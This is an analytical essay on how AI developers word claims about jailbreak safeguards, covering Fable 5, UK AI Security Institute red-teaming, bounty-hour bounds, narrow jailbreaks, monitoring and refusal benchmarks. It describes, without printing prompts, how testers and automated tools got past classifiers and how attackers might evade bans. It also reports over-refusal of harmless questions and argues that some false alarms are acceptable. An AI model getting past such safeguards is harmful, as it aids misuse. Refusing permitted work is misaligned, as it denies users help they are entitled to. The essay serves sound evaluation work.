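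Anthropic changed its claim again three days after the launch. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company wrote that "no testers" had yet found a universal jailbreak, which it described as a method that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. It named the institute among the testers but did not mention the institute's progress. It also left out the restriction to long agentic tasks. If the institute's jailbreak worked on most single questions about hacking, one could reasonably call it universal for that kind of use, and Anthropic's claim would then be true only if limited to long agentic tasks. The institute did not specify how broadly the jailbreak worked. Anthropic could reply that the system card had already defined a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks, which is more than answering questions. The term is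 loose enough for either reading, and Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

Another sentence in the statement is harder to defend. After listing the institute and other testers, Anthropic wrote that "these tests showed" Fable 5's safeguards to be substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model. The institute had expressly warned against using its work for such comparisons. Other tests, including the automated attacks and the partner's single requests, did support a comparison, but the partner had compared Fable 5 only with the models it tested. Anthropic may have had further evidence that it didn't publish. It also wrote the statement within hours of receiving the government's order at 5:21 p.m.

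In the same list, Anthropic offered users' complaints about overly broad blocking as a sign of how strong the safeguards were. Those complaints are evidence that the classifiers block many innocent requests, but they are poor evidence of how well the classifiers stop determined attackers, who word their requests to get past them.

An outside account erred in the opposite direction. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the institute extended its jailbreak to agentic workflows "within days". That leaves out "sometimes" and the failure to complete long tasks reliably. Just before this, CNAS mentions that the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, so readers may well make the comparison that the institute warned against. Someone who read only CNAS might think that Fable 5's safeguards had largely failed, while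 Anthropic's statement on its own might leave the impression that nobody had made any progress against them.

Anthropic also stated the bug bounty's 1,000-hour estimate more firmly in the launch post than in the card. In the card, it reported about 100,000 attempts, which it believed corresponded to "on the order of 1,000 hours" of effort. Those attempts were against Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, while a private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions. In the launch post, Anthropic gave the estimate as "over 1,000 hours" in a passage about Fable 5's classifiers. Anthropic can fairly answer that both models used the same classifier, although the probe that screens requests beforehand was trained on a different model in each case.

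A short phrase can also keep a claim true. Anthropic wrote in the launch post that on more complex and realistic tasks it had seen no successful jailbreaks "on our production system". Yet the card describes how Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent five days adapting an older attack to the launch configuration and then got past Fable 5's safeguards to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. The model behind the safeguards in that test was Opus 4.8, so the test was not run on the production system, but few readers of the launch post would have guessed that the phrase excluded such a result.

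When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model, but that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities" because of its safeguards. Both products use the same underlying model. The claim about Fable 5 describes what users can get while the classifiers work, but it reads like a description of the model itself. An official who read it that way might conclude that jailbreaking Fable 5 would give attackers no new capabilities.

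### What other developers leave undefined

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers models that OpenAI judged to have reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it applied "our strongest safeguards yet" and that, after observing "regressions in jailbreak resistance", it adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests. These statements are compatible if "safeguards" means the whole system, including classifiers and monitoring, and "jailbreak resistance" means the model's own training. The system could be stronger overall even if the model had become easier to trick. The quoted sentences don't show what OpenAI measured to conclude that these safeguards were its strongest, or how much of the regression remained after the adjustment. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI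 with reporting the problem plainly but thinks the adjustment only partly fixed it.

Anthropic made a more modest claim for Fable 5.1, which it released with "the same biological safeguards" as Fable 5. It also acknowledged some uncertainty in its judgement of the biological risk. The claim about safeguards is easy to check, at least for someone inside the company, but it leaves open whether the same safeguards give the same protection. That depends on whether the newer model could do more harm if someone got past them.

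The 2025 examples from Google DeepMind and xAI show the companies' early claims, not their current ones. Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* notes that Google DeepMind's report did not specify that its classifiers blocked dangerous answers, let alone how well. This left outsiders with almost nothing to refute. xAI had published refusal figures, so Stein-Perlman could challenge them with the requests about sarin. xAI could have answered that such requests fell outside its test, but then readers would have needed to know what the test covered.

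In 2025, OpenAI described the danger more carefully than the protection. When it launched ChatGPT Agent, it said it was treating the model as highly capable in biology although it had no "definitive evidence" that this was warranted. But it said only that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk of theft, and it used almost the same wording for GPT-5.6's safeguards in 2026.

Judging developers by the flaws in their wording can penalize those that disclose more. Critics can compare Anthropic's statements with the UK institute's findings only because Anthropic printed those findings in full. A company that publishes a single vague sentence gives critics much less to examine and may look better as a result.

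### How qualifications get lost

Critics can also overlook the qualifications in a developer's claims. Anthropic's 2025 announcement of its stronger safeguards mostly discussed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, but a footnote limited the new protection to biological weapons. A group of outside testers then posted a Twitter thread about getting instructions for a chemical weapon from the model, and treated this as a breach of the new safeguards. When the thread came up again in 2026, in an online discussion of version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, one participant pointed out that the new safeguards had not covered chemical weapons. One of the testers then apologised and explained that they had missed the footnote.

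Anthropic had put an essential limit where readers could easily miss it, and the testers accused the company of failure without reading the announcement closely enough. The thread's broader point was still right after the correction, because the same group later found a general way past the biological filters. Finding it took roughly 40 person-hours, and Anthropic patched the flaw after the group reported it. But the original thread was not evidence that the biological filters could be broken, and people were still citing it months later.

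Press reports shorten claims further. On the day of Fable 5's launch, Axios described safeguards that "prevent everyday coders from using the model to hack infrastructure". "Everyday coders" might be a deliberate limit, implying that skilled attackers could still get through, or just a phrase for ordinary users. Anthropic also used the word "prevent" in the system card but added that breaking the safeguards was possible. The Axios sentence has no such plain warning. SC Media's news report was more complete. It included the institute's early success with single questions, the partial extension to agentic tasks and the failure to complete long ones, and it quoted the warning against comparing the results with those for other models.

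Qualifications can be lost without anyone being dishonest. Footnotes, adverbs such as "sometimes" and phrases such as "on long-form agentic tasks" are easy to cut because the sentence still makes sense without them. People who summarise a document also tend to keep the part that is relevant to their own point. On June 12, Anthropic kept the part about the absence of a universal jailbreak. CNAS, which was arguing that governments should prepare for more jailbreaks, kept the part about the speed of the attack.

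### Hedges, bold claims and lack of space

Critics of hedged safeguard claims are concerned about wording that testing can't disprove. Anthropic's phrase "extremely difficult, though not impossible" would fit almost any result. Even if somebody broke the safeguards, the claim could stand, because Anthropic never said that breaking them was impossible. A claim with a specific limit is easier to check, just as a buyer can test whether a watch is water-resistant to 50 metres but not whether it is "extremely water-resistant though not invulnerable".

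When the government intervened, Anthropic said it had expected universal jailbreaks to appear eventually and had "stated this clearly" at launch. It was entitled to rely on this, since the warning was on record and a promise of perfect protection would have been far worse. But a general prediction that jailbreaks will happen doesn't help decide whether a particular one is more serious than the developer expected.

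The prediction that the classifiers would withstand several days of expert attack is better, but it still needs a definition of failure. The UK institute got answers to single questions within hours. If that counts as failure, the document that contains the prediction also contains the result that refutes it. If only complete agentic tasks count, the prediction held in the institute's test. Anthropic probably meant agentic tasks, because it weighted the classifiers' training towards them as the main route to widespread abuse. The objection therefore applies to hedges that have neither a number nor a definition of failure. It doesn't apply to hedges that narrow a claim, such as adding "on long-form agentic tasks" to "no universal jailbreak", which made the claim weaker but easier to check.

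The opposite complaint is that categorical claims mislead. Few readers of a launch post know how often a classifier fails, so they can't easily judge how much to qualify the word "safe". Anthropic could fairly answer that people call cars and medicines safe without meaning that they never hurt anyone, but drivers have long experience of cars, and medicines come with lists of side effects. It is harder to establish whether the word changed anyone's decision. The wording in Axios suggests that one newsroom took the claim more or less at face value, while US officials ordered restrictions three days later.

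Anthropic's launch post had room for more of the UK AI Security Institute's findings. The system card runs to more than 300 pages, and no announcement could include all its qualifications. The post's main text did include the most important one, that universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to rule out, but it also covered the model's results in two video games. A reasonable test for keeping a qualification is whether it would change someone's decision about how far to trust the safeguards. The institute's early success passes that test and fits in one sentence: "The UK AI Security Institute got answers to single hacking questions within hours, and partial help with longer tasks after two more days, but no reliable completion of long tasks." That is about fifteen words longer than the clause Anthropic published.

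## What "no universal jailbreak found" shows

Anthropic's main claim was only about universal jailbreaks, so it could give the UK AI Security Institute's early success against Fable 5 only a clause. Whether universal jailbreaks are the right thing to look for depends on how much help an attacker needs. Anthropic gave its view on this in May 2025, when it first switched on the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

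### Why developers look for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but did not specify how robust. Anthropic explained in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that nobody could yet put a well-grounded number on the risk. It therefore set itself the qualitative task of identifying the most likely ways AI could help someone get and use such a weapon, and putting significant obstacles in the way.

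The biosecurity specialists Anthropic consulted thought AI would mostly contribute through long processes that require repeated interactions. Anthropic concluded that someone with only basic scientific training would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. A jailbreak that extracts one answer would barely help such a person, but one that works on nearly every question would give them continuing guidance. The company therefore concentrated on "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which also leave the model's answers detailed and accurate. When Anthropic first wrote the requirement, universal jailbreaks for AI models were easy to find and almost anyone could use them, and the company wanted to end that.

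Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that the ASL-3 measures do not aim "to defend against non-universal jailbreaks". It acknowledged in the longer report that a non-expert might get a useful plan from a short exchange and then carry it out without AI. Anthropic had no confident view of how likely this was, "provisionally excluded" such threats from its main analysis, and accepted that its protection against them was weaker.

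OpenAI makes a similar argument about hacking in its system card for GPT-5.6. It is less concerned about jailbreaks that work on only one task, because serious help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. If an attacker needed a separate jailbreak for each exchange, it argues, the effort required would rise exponentially. But that is true only when failures have lasting consequences, such as the loss of an account. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the attacker gets past the safeguards nine times out of ten at each one. If a single failure ends the attempt, about one attempt in 200 succeeds. But if the attacker can repeat a failed step, completing all 50 steps takes about 56 tries on average.

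### What testers have found

Most of the published hour counts come from Anthropic, which has used much the same design since 2025. Testers usually get eight questions about weapons and look for one strategy that extracts answers to all of them. An AI grader compares each answer with a list of points a good answer would contain. The grader also considers whether the answer offers concrete steps, under the grading instructions in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the Anthropic paper that introduced the method. In the later tests, an answer passes if it earns at least half the score that a model without safeguards gets.

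In the first study, 405 invited testers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on most questions. Anthropic then ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50.

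The best-known result comes from January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of classifiers that Anthropic built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 using less compute. Testers competing for rewards of up to $35,000 made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody got passing answers to all eight questions, but one attack, which took 30 hours to develop, got answers to more than five.

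Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. By that definition, the attack that answered six of the eight questions arguably brings the count to one. Their headline count is zero because it includes only attacks that answered all eight. CNAS reported the result as zero universal jailbreaks but added that testers had found narrower ones.

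The Fable 5 bounty later added about 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, mostly spent on Opus 4.8.

The UK AI Security Institute instead has specialists try to break a system and records how long it takes. Davies's figures, a rise from ten minutes to seven hours, came from this work. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. The times have not clearly kept rising since then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, published in April 2026, described the model's safeguards as the company's strongest set to date. The institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to The Decoder, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the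 final version.

With GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked on long agentic tasks and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Its testers had inside information that real attackers lack, so a criminal would probably need longer. The time taken to find jailbreaks also reflects improvements in the testers' methods, and the tests covered different kinds of misuse, so it is a poor guide to whether safeguards in general are getting stronger.

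OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports results for a more recent model. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model able to do the relevant tasks. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added further protections in response. OpenAI did not say how many hours the outside testers spent or mention any test of these safeguards by the UK institute. In November, it reported that jailbreak resistance had regressed in GPT-6.2, so a good result for Astra may not apply to the next model.

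### How much a count of zero rules out

Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that every hour of work is equally likely to produce one. The chance of finding none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To get a 95% upper bound on the rate, set this chance to 5% and solve for λ:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T.

If the true rate were higher than this bound, the testers would have found at least one jailbreak more than 95% of the time. For 1,000 hours without a jailbreak, the bound is 0.003 per hour, or one every 333 hours. Another 10,000 hours of similar effort, about a year of full-time work for five people, could yield up to about 30 jailbreaks. It could also yield none, because the bound is the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well, not a best guess.

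| Test without a universal jailbreak | Hours | Upper bound per hour | Expected finds in 10,000 similar hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first study | 3,000 | 0.001 | up to 10 |
| January 2026 classifiers, if a find must answer all eight questions | 1,736 | 0.0017 | up to 17 |
| Fable 5 bounty | about 1,000 | 0.003 | up to 30 |

If the January attack that answered more than five questions counts as a find, the bound for that test rises to about 0.0027 finds per hour, or 27 in 10,000 hours. The hours are also estimates, and Anthropic derived the January figure from activity logs. If the real total for Fable 5 was 500 hours, the bound for that test doubles.

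Small counts also make it difficult to show that one safeguard is better than another. Cunningham and colleagues rank four generations of classifiers by how many attacks per thousand attempts got answers to more than five questions. The newest did best, with one such attack in 198,000 attempts, against five in 569,000 for its predecessor and 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. But if the newest were no better than its predecessor, there would be about a 48% chance of one success or none. Even if it were no better than the oldest, the chance would be about 12%. The newest system is probably stronger, since its design also did well against a fixed collection of earlier attacks, but the red-teaming count is weak evidence for this.

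### Why one hour of testing is not like another

The calculation treats all testers as equally able, but the public challenge suggests they are not. About 1.2% of the people who passed its first question finished all eight. If only such people can find a universal jailbreak, and everyone works for the same length of time, then 1,000 hours of testing include only about 12 hours of work by able testers. The upper bound on their rate is then 3/12 finds per hour, or one every four hours. This exaggerates the problem, because able testers probably persist for longer and bounty programmes can select whom they invite, but a large total of testing hours can still include little expert work.

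How the hours are divided also matters. The fastest completion of the public challenge took an estimated 33 hours. A thousand people who each gave up after an hour would have added 1,000 hours to the total and almost certainly found nothing, even though the safeguards could be beaten.

The size of the reward affects who keeps looking for jailbreaks. Anthropic calculated in 2025 that a top bounty of $26,000 would pay a skilled tester $520 an hour if a good jailbreak took 50 hours. At the upper bound from the January test, finding one takes an average of 579 hours, so even the higher reward of $35,000 comes to about $60 an hour, with a real chance of earning nothing. As safeguards improve, the best testers may therefore leave the programme for better-paid work, while an attacker who hopes to steal millions has more reason to continue.

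Fable 5 illustrates the difference that testers' skill can make. Even at the upper bound for its bounty programme, the chance of finding a universal jailbreak in any given five hours is only about 1.5%. Yet specialists at the UK institute found their jailbreak for single hacking questions within hours. The two tests differed in target and goal, but the specialists still found a weakness that Anthropic's count of zero did not indicate.

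Testers also learn from one another, and people who know the same techniques tend to try the same things, so the second thousand hours may largely repeat the first. When a technique works, variations on it often work too, so finds come in clusters. The 30 finds in the calculation might be 30 versions of one idea. That would make them easier to fix together, but an attacker needs only one and can copy it without being able to invent it.

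Automation further weakens the link between hours and results. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme made 569,000 attempts on the January system's predecessor, and nobody got all eight questions answered. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is close to a direct test of whether a clean bounty result can be trusted, and this one could not be. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and CNAS thinks the technique has made such jailbreaks easier to find.

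Developers can automate their searches too. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of specialised chip time looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best jailbreak it found initially succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The UK institute's testers still broke the system in every round, so even a large automated search can miss what a few experts find.

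### When a narrow jailbreak is enough

A capable group may not need a universal jailbreak. Its members already know most of what they need, so they can look for a separate narrow jailbreak for each of the few difficult steps where they want help. Safeguards can have many such gaps even when no one has found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later tested the system from its first study, which had withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks, on attacks that had got detailed answers from an early version. It blocked 93.1% of them, so about one in 14 still got through. The version Anthropic was preparing for release blocked 98.3%.

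The public challenge gives some idea of how long it takes to work one question at a time. Even testers who had answers to seven questions needed at least three more hours of active work for the eighth. At three hours each, 30 answers would take 90 hours, or a little over two working weeks. Three hours was the minimum, though, and the testers were unusually skilled. They also had a grader to tell them when an answer was good enough, and on the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback. A real attacker has no such grader. A novice who gets past the safeguards may be unable to tell a correct answer from a wrong one stated confidently, though an expert often can.

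The objection is therefore weaker against the original ASL-3 reasoning, which was about people with basic training, than against using the same test for expert groups. Anthropic has since widened its concern to include such groups, and when it launched Fable 5, it cited well-resourced malicious actors as one reason for its very broad biology and chemistry filter. This partly answers the objection, because such a filter also catches many of the ordinary-looking questions an expert group might ask. But a count of universal jailbreaks doesn't measure how well the filter stops a group that needs only five answers.

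The problem is sharper for attacks on software, because a single working exploit for a widely used program can do a great deal of damage with no further help from the model. OpenAI's reply for GPT-5.6 was that producing such an exploit takes many steps, and its safeguards can intervene at any of them. That is a fair point about the model's work, but attackers need to do less and less of the work themselves. By September, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". An attacker might then need to make only one request, and a narrow jailbreak that held up for that one task could be enough.

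OpenAI appears to have taken this into account. For Astra, it still gives priority to jailbreaks that attackers can reuse widely, but its threat model also includes failures on a single task if they enable an important step towards severe harm. This is a better standard for hacking than universality alone. It also helps explain why Anthropic could not show how dangerous the reported jailbreak behind the June export controls was by calling it "narrow".

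### Making attacks slow enough to detect

Developers can reply that they never promised zero jailbreaks. Anthropic aimed only to make Fable 5's remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch in time. In 2025 it had published a forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. The upper end is 73 days a year, probably more than most people would expect when they read that nobody has found a universal jailbreak.

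Anthropic considered this acceptable partly because it expected jailbreaks to make the answers worse, and there is some evidence that they do. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. But the loss varies a lot between attacks and can be negligible. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks when using the best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, and 83.6% without it.

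Anthropic also expected to repair its classifiers quickly. It tested this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, using the first half to train a new classifier and the second half to test it. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. The new classifier also blocked more harmless questions, with the rate rising from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of biology questions. A quick repair helps only once the company learns that a jailbreak exists. Anthropic thought it unlikely that an attacker would find one well before the bounty hunters and hobbyists did. That is plausible if the attacker is an amateur, but less so if it is a team with expert staff and automated tools.

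Detecting attackers while they search for a jailbreak could make a large difference. The January testers averaged about 114 attempts an hour, so a jailbreak that takes 30 hours to develop would involve roughly 3,400 attempts at that pace. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the attacker permanently banned, the developer would stop about 97% of attackers before they finished. Real attackers can open new accounts or practise on other systems, so the true figure is surely lower. But bounty hunters and the UK institute work with the developer's permission and don't have to hide, so the times they take to find a jailbreak don't reflect this protection.

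Monitoring works best when it has many chances to catch misuse. OpenAI reports that its monitors for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of deliberately difficult biology examples and 80.6% of the cyber ones. A weapons project that needs dozens of answers gives such monitors dozens of chances, whether the attacker uses one universal jailbreak or 30 narrow ones. Someone who borrows a working jailbreak and asks for a single exploit gives them far fewer, and may have the exploit before anyone reviews the account.

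## Refusing offensive requests is different from preventing catastrophic misuse

Most of what a chatbot refuses has nothing to do with weapons. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 15 kinds of harmful request that Beam, the company's first open-weight model, should refuse. The list includes biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but also slurs, pornography, scam scripts and long passages of copyrighted text. The company's headline figure averages all 15, so it combines refusals that exist for very different reasons.

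### Two reasons to refuse

Training a model not to use slurs protects users from abuse and the developer from embarrassment, whereas training it not to explain how to spread a pathogen is meant to prevent mass deaths. A developer would want the model to refuse the pathogen request even if the conversation never became public.

The two kinds of request also come from different people. Requests for offensive output come mostly from ordinary users who are bored, angry or curious, and few of them will spend a week trying to get it. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) explains that Anthropic aimed its 2025 safeguards at individuals or groups with basic technical training who want to make and use a weapon. There are far fewer of these people, but they have much more reason to keep trying. They also need more from the model, because a novice's weapons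 project probably takes dozens of accurate answers, while a slur does its damage in one.

This affects which errors a developer can tolerate. If a safeguard stops 99% of insults, it prevents about 99% of the harm they do, and the company can apologise for the rest. Stopping 99% of dangerous biology answers is worth much less if an attacker can ask again. However, a developer can reasonably accept more false alarms about mass-casualty weapons than about bad language. A commenter on *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* described Claude Opus cutting off an answer about how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets, apparently because the setting included genetically engineered cat people. That false alarm was silly, but it did little harm and is worth accepting if the same filter also stops a real attack.

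A company can measure offensive output by counting bad answers, but for catastrophic misuse that count is only a proxy for uplift. Reflection AI tried to measure uplift more directly by giving 20 people without a science background five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used a rival open-weight model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. A model may therefore answer biology questions it should refuse without bringing most novices closer to a weapon. This evidence is weak, however, because the test covered only 20 people and one virus and included no laboratory work.

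Many refusals are meant to prevent harm that is more serious than offense but not catastrophic. Advice on suicide methods, for example, can kill someone. These harms usually affect one person or a few people at a time, so a safeguard that stops most of the bad answers prevents most of the harm, which is not true of answers that could help someone cause a pandemic.

### How one safety score merges them

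A typical safety score is a weighted average. If *r* is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses in a category and *w* is the weight of that category, the score is the sum of *w* × *r* over all categories, with weights that add up to 1.

A benchmark might have ten equally weighted categories, one of which is biology. If Model A refuses 98% of requests in the other nine categories but only 40% in biology, it scores 92.2%. If Model B refuses 90% in the other nine and 95% in biology, it scores 90.5%. Model A looks safer, although it answers twelve times as many of the dangerous biology requests.

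If biology has weight *w*, model A scores 98 − 58*w* and model B scores 90 + 5*w*. Model B moves ahead once *w* exceeds about 0.13, slightly above the equal share of 0.1, so the ranking can depend on a small difference in weights that nobody has argued for. If one dangerous biology answer counted as much as 1,000 offensive ones, *w* would be about 0.99 and the scores would be roughly 41% and 95%. The figure of 1,000 is invented, and any real one would be very hard to defend, which is one reason to publish results by category.

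Beam and its competitors show the same effect on a smaller scale. Reflection AI tested them on 100 human-written conversations per category. The table's averages for models other than Beam are simple means of the published category figures. The last column comes from BioTIER, a separate set of expert-written biology questions.

| Model | Average of 15 categories | Hate speech | Biological weapons | BioTIER, high-risk questions |
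|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 88.9% | 89.5% | 83.3% | 64.6% |
| Muse Glimmer | 85.7% | 83.9% | 87.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.1% | 95.0% | 78.1% | 61.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 80.6% | 94.0% | 67.1% | 35.9% or lower |

Beam has the best average of the four, but Muse Glimmer refuses more in biology on both measures. Muse Glimmer refuses less than Beam elsewhere, and the gap is largest on adult sexual content, where it refuses 71.4% of requests and Beam refuses 96.0%. Nemotron 3 Ultra is only 3.5 points behind GPT-OSS-120B on average, but at least 25 points behind on BioTIER.

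Biological weapons are Beam's weakest category of the 15, and its refusal rate drops by almost another 19 points on BioTIER, probably because the specialists' questions are harder to recognise as dangerous. Stricter grading is unlikely to explain the drop, because BioTIER's graders count a reply that gives only general background as a refusal, whereas Reflection AI's own test counts a general answer to a harmful request as a failure.

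Reflection AI put the 88.9% figure in its abstract, but it also published the results by category and used separate tests to assess Beam's biological risk. Someone who read only the abstract would not know that Beam answered about a third of the high-risk biology questions.

### What BioTIER measures

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes BioTIER's aim as a balance between refusing dangerous questions and answering harmless ones. According to *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote 542 questions by hand. Of these, 249 concern the narrow set of topics most relevant to a catastrophe, and 149 concern legitimate research that someone could misuse. A model should refuse both kinds when a member of the public asks. The other 144 are harmless, though many are deliberately close to the boundary, and a model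 should answer them.

The team asked each of 52 models every question ten times. Refusal rates for the high-risk questions ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the most overcautious, answering only 76.3% of the harmless questions, while most models answered more than 98%.

Even a refusal score limited to biology can hide a weakness in one theme. Marshall and colleagues found that a single theme, which they leave unnamed for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the high-risk questions that the four best models wrongly answered. These models answered up to 83% of the questions in that theme, and most of the 52 models answered all of them. An attacker interested in that theme would get little resistance from a model with an overall refusal rate above 94%.

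Low scores also need careful interpretation. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% of the high-risk questions and Claude Sonnet 4 only 28.1%, because Anthropic concentrates its strongest protections on its most capable models. If the weaker models could give an attacker little help, the company may have been right to focus its effort elsewhere. A developer might also disagree with SecureBio about whether the public should get answers about dual-use research.

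Scores can also change without a new model. When the team repeated the test in July 2026, weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, apparently because Google had added a filter outside the model. GPT-5.5's score had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. SecureBio now keeps a public tracker because of these changes.

BioTIER's main limitation is that it tests only single, direct questions, without jailbreaks. A model that scores 96% could therefore still be vulnerable to a jailbreak that gets past nearly every refusal. BioTIER's graders also don't check whether an answer is correct or useful.

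### Jailbreaks by category in Anthropic's models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models with automated jailbreak attacks, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An uncensored AI model conducted the attacks with no human expert involved. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges, all from different companies, rated the answer as harmful. Two kinds of attack ran in full against all three models, with 15,652 attempts per model. The table gives the share that succeeded, with several percentages calculated from the study's published counts.

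| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, hate speech and bias | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Privacy | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Physical safety, including self-harm and drugs | 4.2% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Crime and fraud | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Misinformation and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Sexual, violent and culturally offensive content | 5.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
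| Copyright and other ownership | 2.1% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| Bad advice and manipulation | 3.8% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| All requests | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

Fable 5.1 has the worst total, but attacks on cybersecurity succeeded almost eight times as often against Opus 4.8. On this evidence, Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone worried about hacking, and Opus 4.8 is better for someone worried about fraud or hate speech.

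The weights matter here too, although they come only from the number of requests in each category. Cybersecurity makes up about 9% of the requests, and bad advice and manipulation about 20%. If every cybersecurity attempt against Fable 5 had succeeded, its overall attack success rate would have been 12%, and one could still have written that the model resisted 88% of attacks.

Franco also distinguishes refusing from being hard to break. Fable 5 replied to only 56.1% of the attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8, and an empty reply can't count as harmful. Among the attempts that got a reply, the more elaborate of the two attacks succeeded about equally often, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Much of Fable 5's advantage against this attack therefore came from answering less often. Empty replies are still useful because an attacker learns nothing from them, but answering less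 often may also hurt honest users.

The study has no separate category for biological or chemical weapons, so it can't test the safeguards that Anthropic considers most important. It also doesn't model all the protections around a deployed product, such as output filters and account monitoring. The attacks on Fable 5.1 came from a newer model than those on the other two, which could account for some of the difference. Nobody has checked the judges' verdicts by hand on a large scale. The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of the suspected successes, while the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. If a single judge's vote were enough to confirm a success, Opus 4.8 would do slightly worse than Fable 5.1 overall.

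### When a safety score measures something else

Some safety scores rise simply because models get more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term for presenting such gains as progress on safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. This is narrower than AlgoSoc's 2023 complaint about the politics of a summit.

The researchers first collected models' results on ordinary tests of ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. From these they extracted the single factor that explained the most variation between models, about 71% among 26 chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between models' positions on that factor and their scores on each safety benchmark. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. For comparison, they note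 that scores on the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams have a correlation of 81.5%. Several tests of social bias showed only weak correlations, and more capable models did worse on a test of flattery.

If a company averaged scores on tests like ETHICS with refusal rates, the resulting safety score would tend to rise with each more capable model. A more capable model can also give better help to an attacker who has jailbroken it, so the safety score could rise even as the potential for harm increases.

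Refusal rates are a less convincing example of safetywashing. The Gemini 2.5 models were among Google's most capable in 2025, but they refused only about 9% to 12% of BioTIER's high-risk questions. How often a model refuses depends heavily on what its developer trains and filters for, so a high refusal rate in biology probably reflects deliberate safety work. A high refusal rate in another area should not be assumed to reflect the same work.

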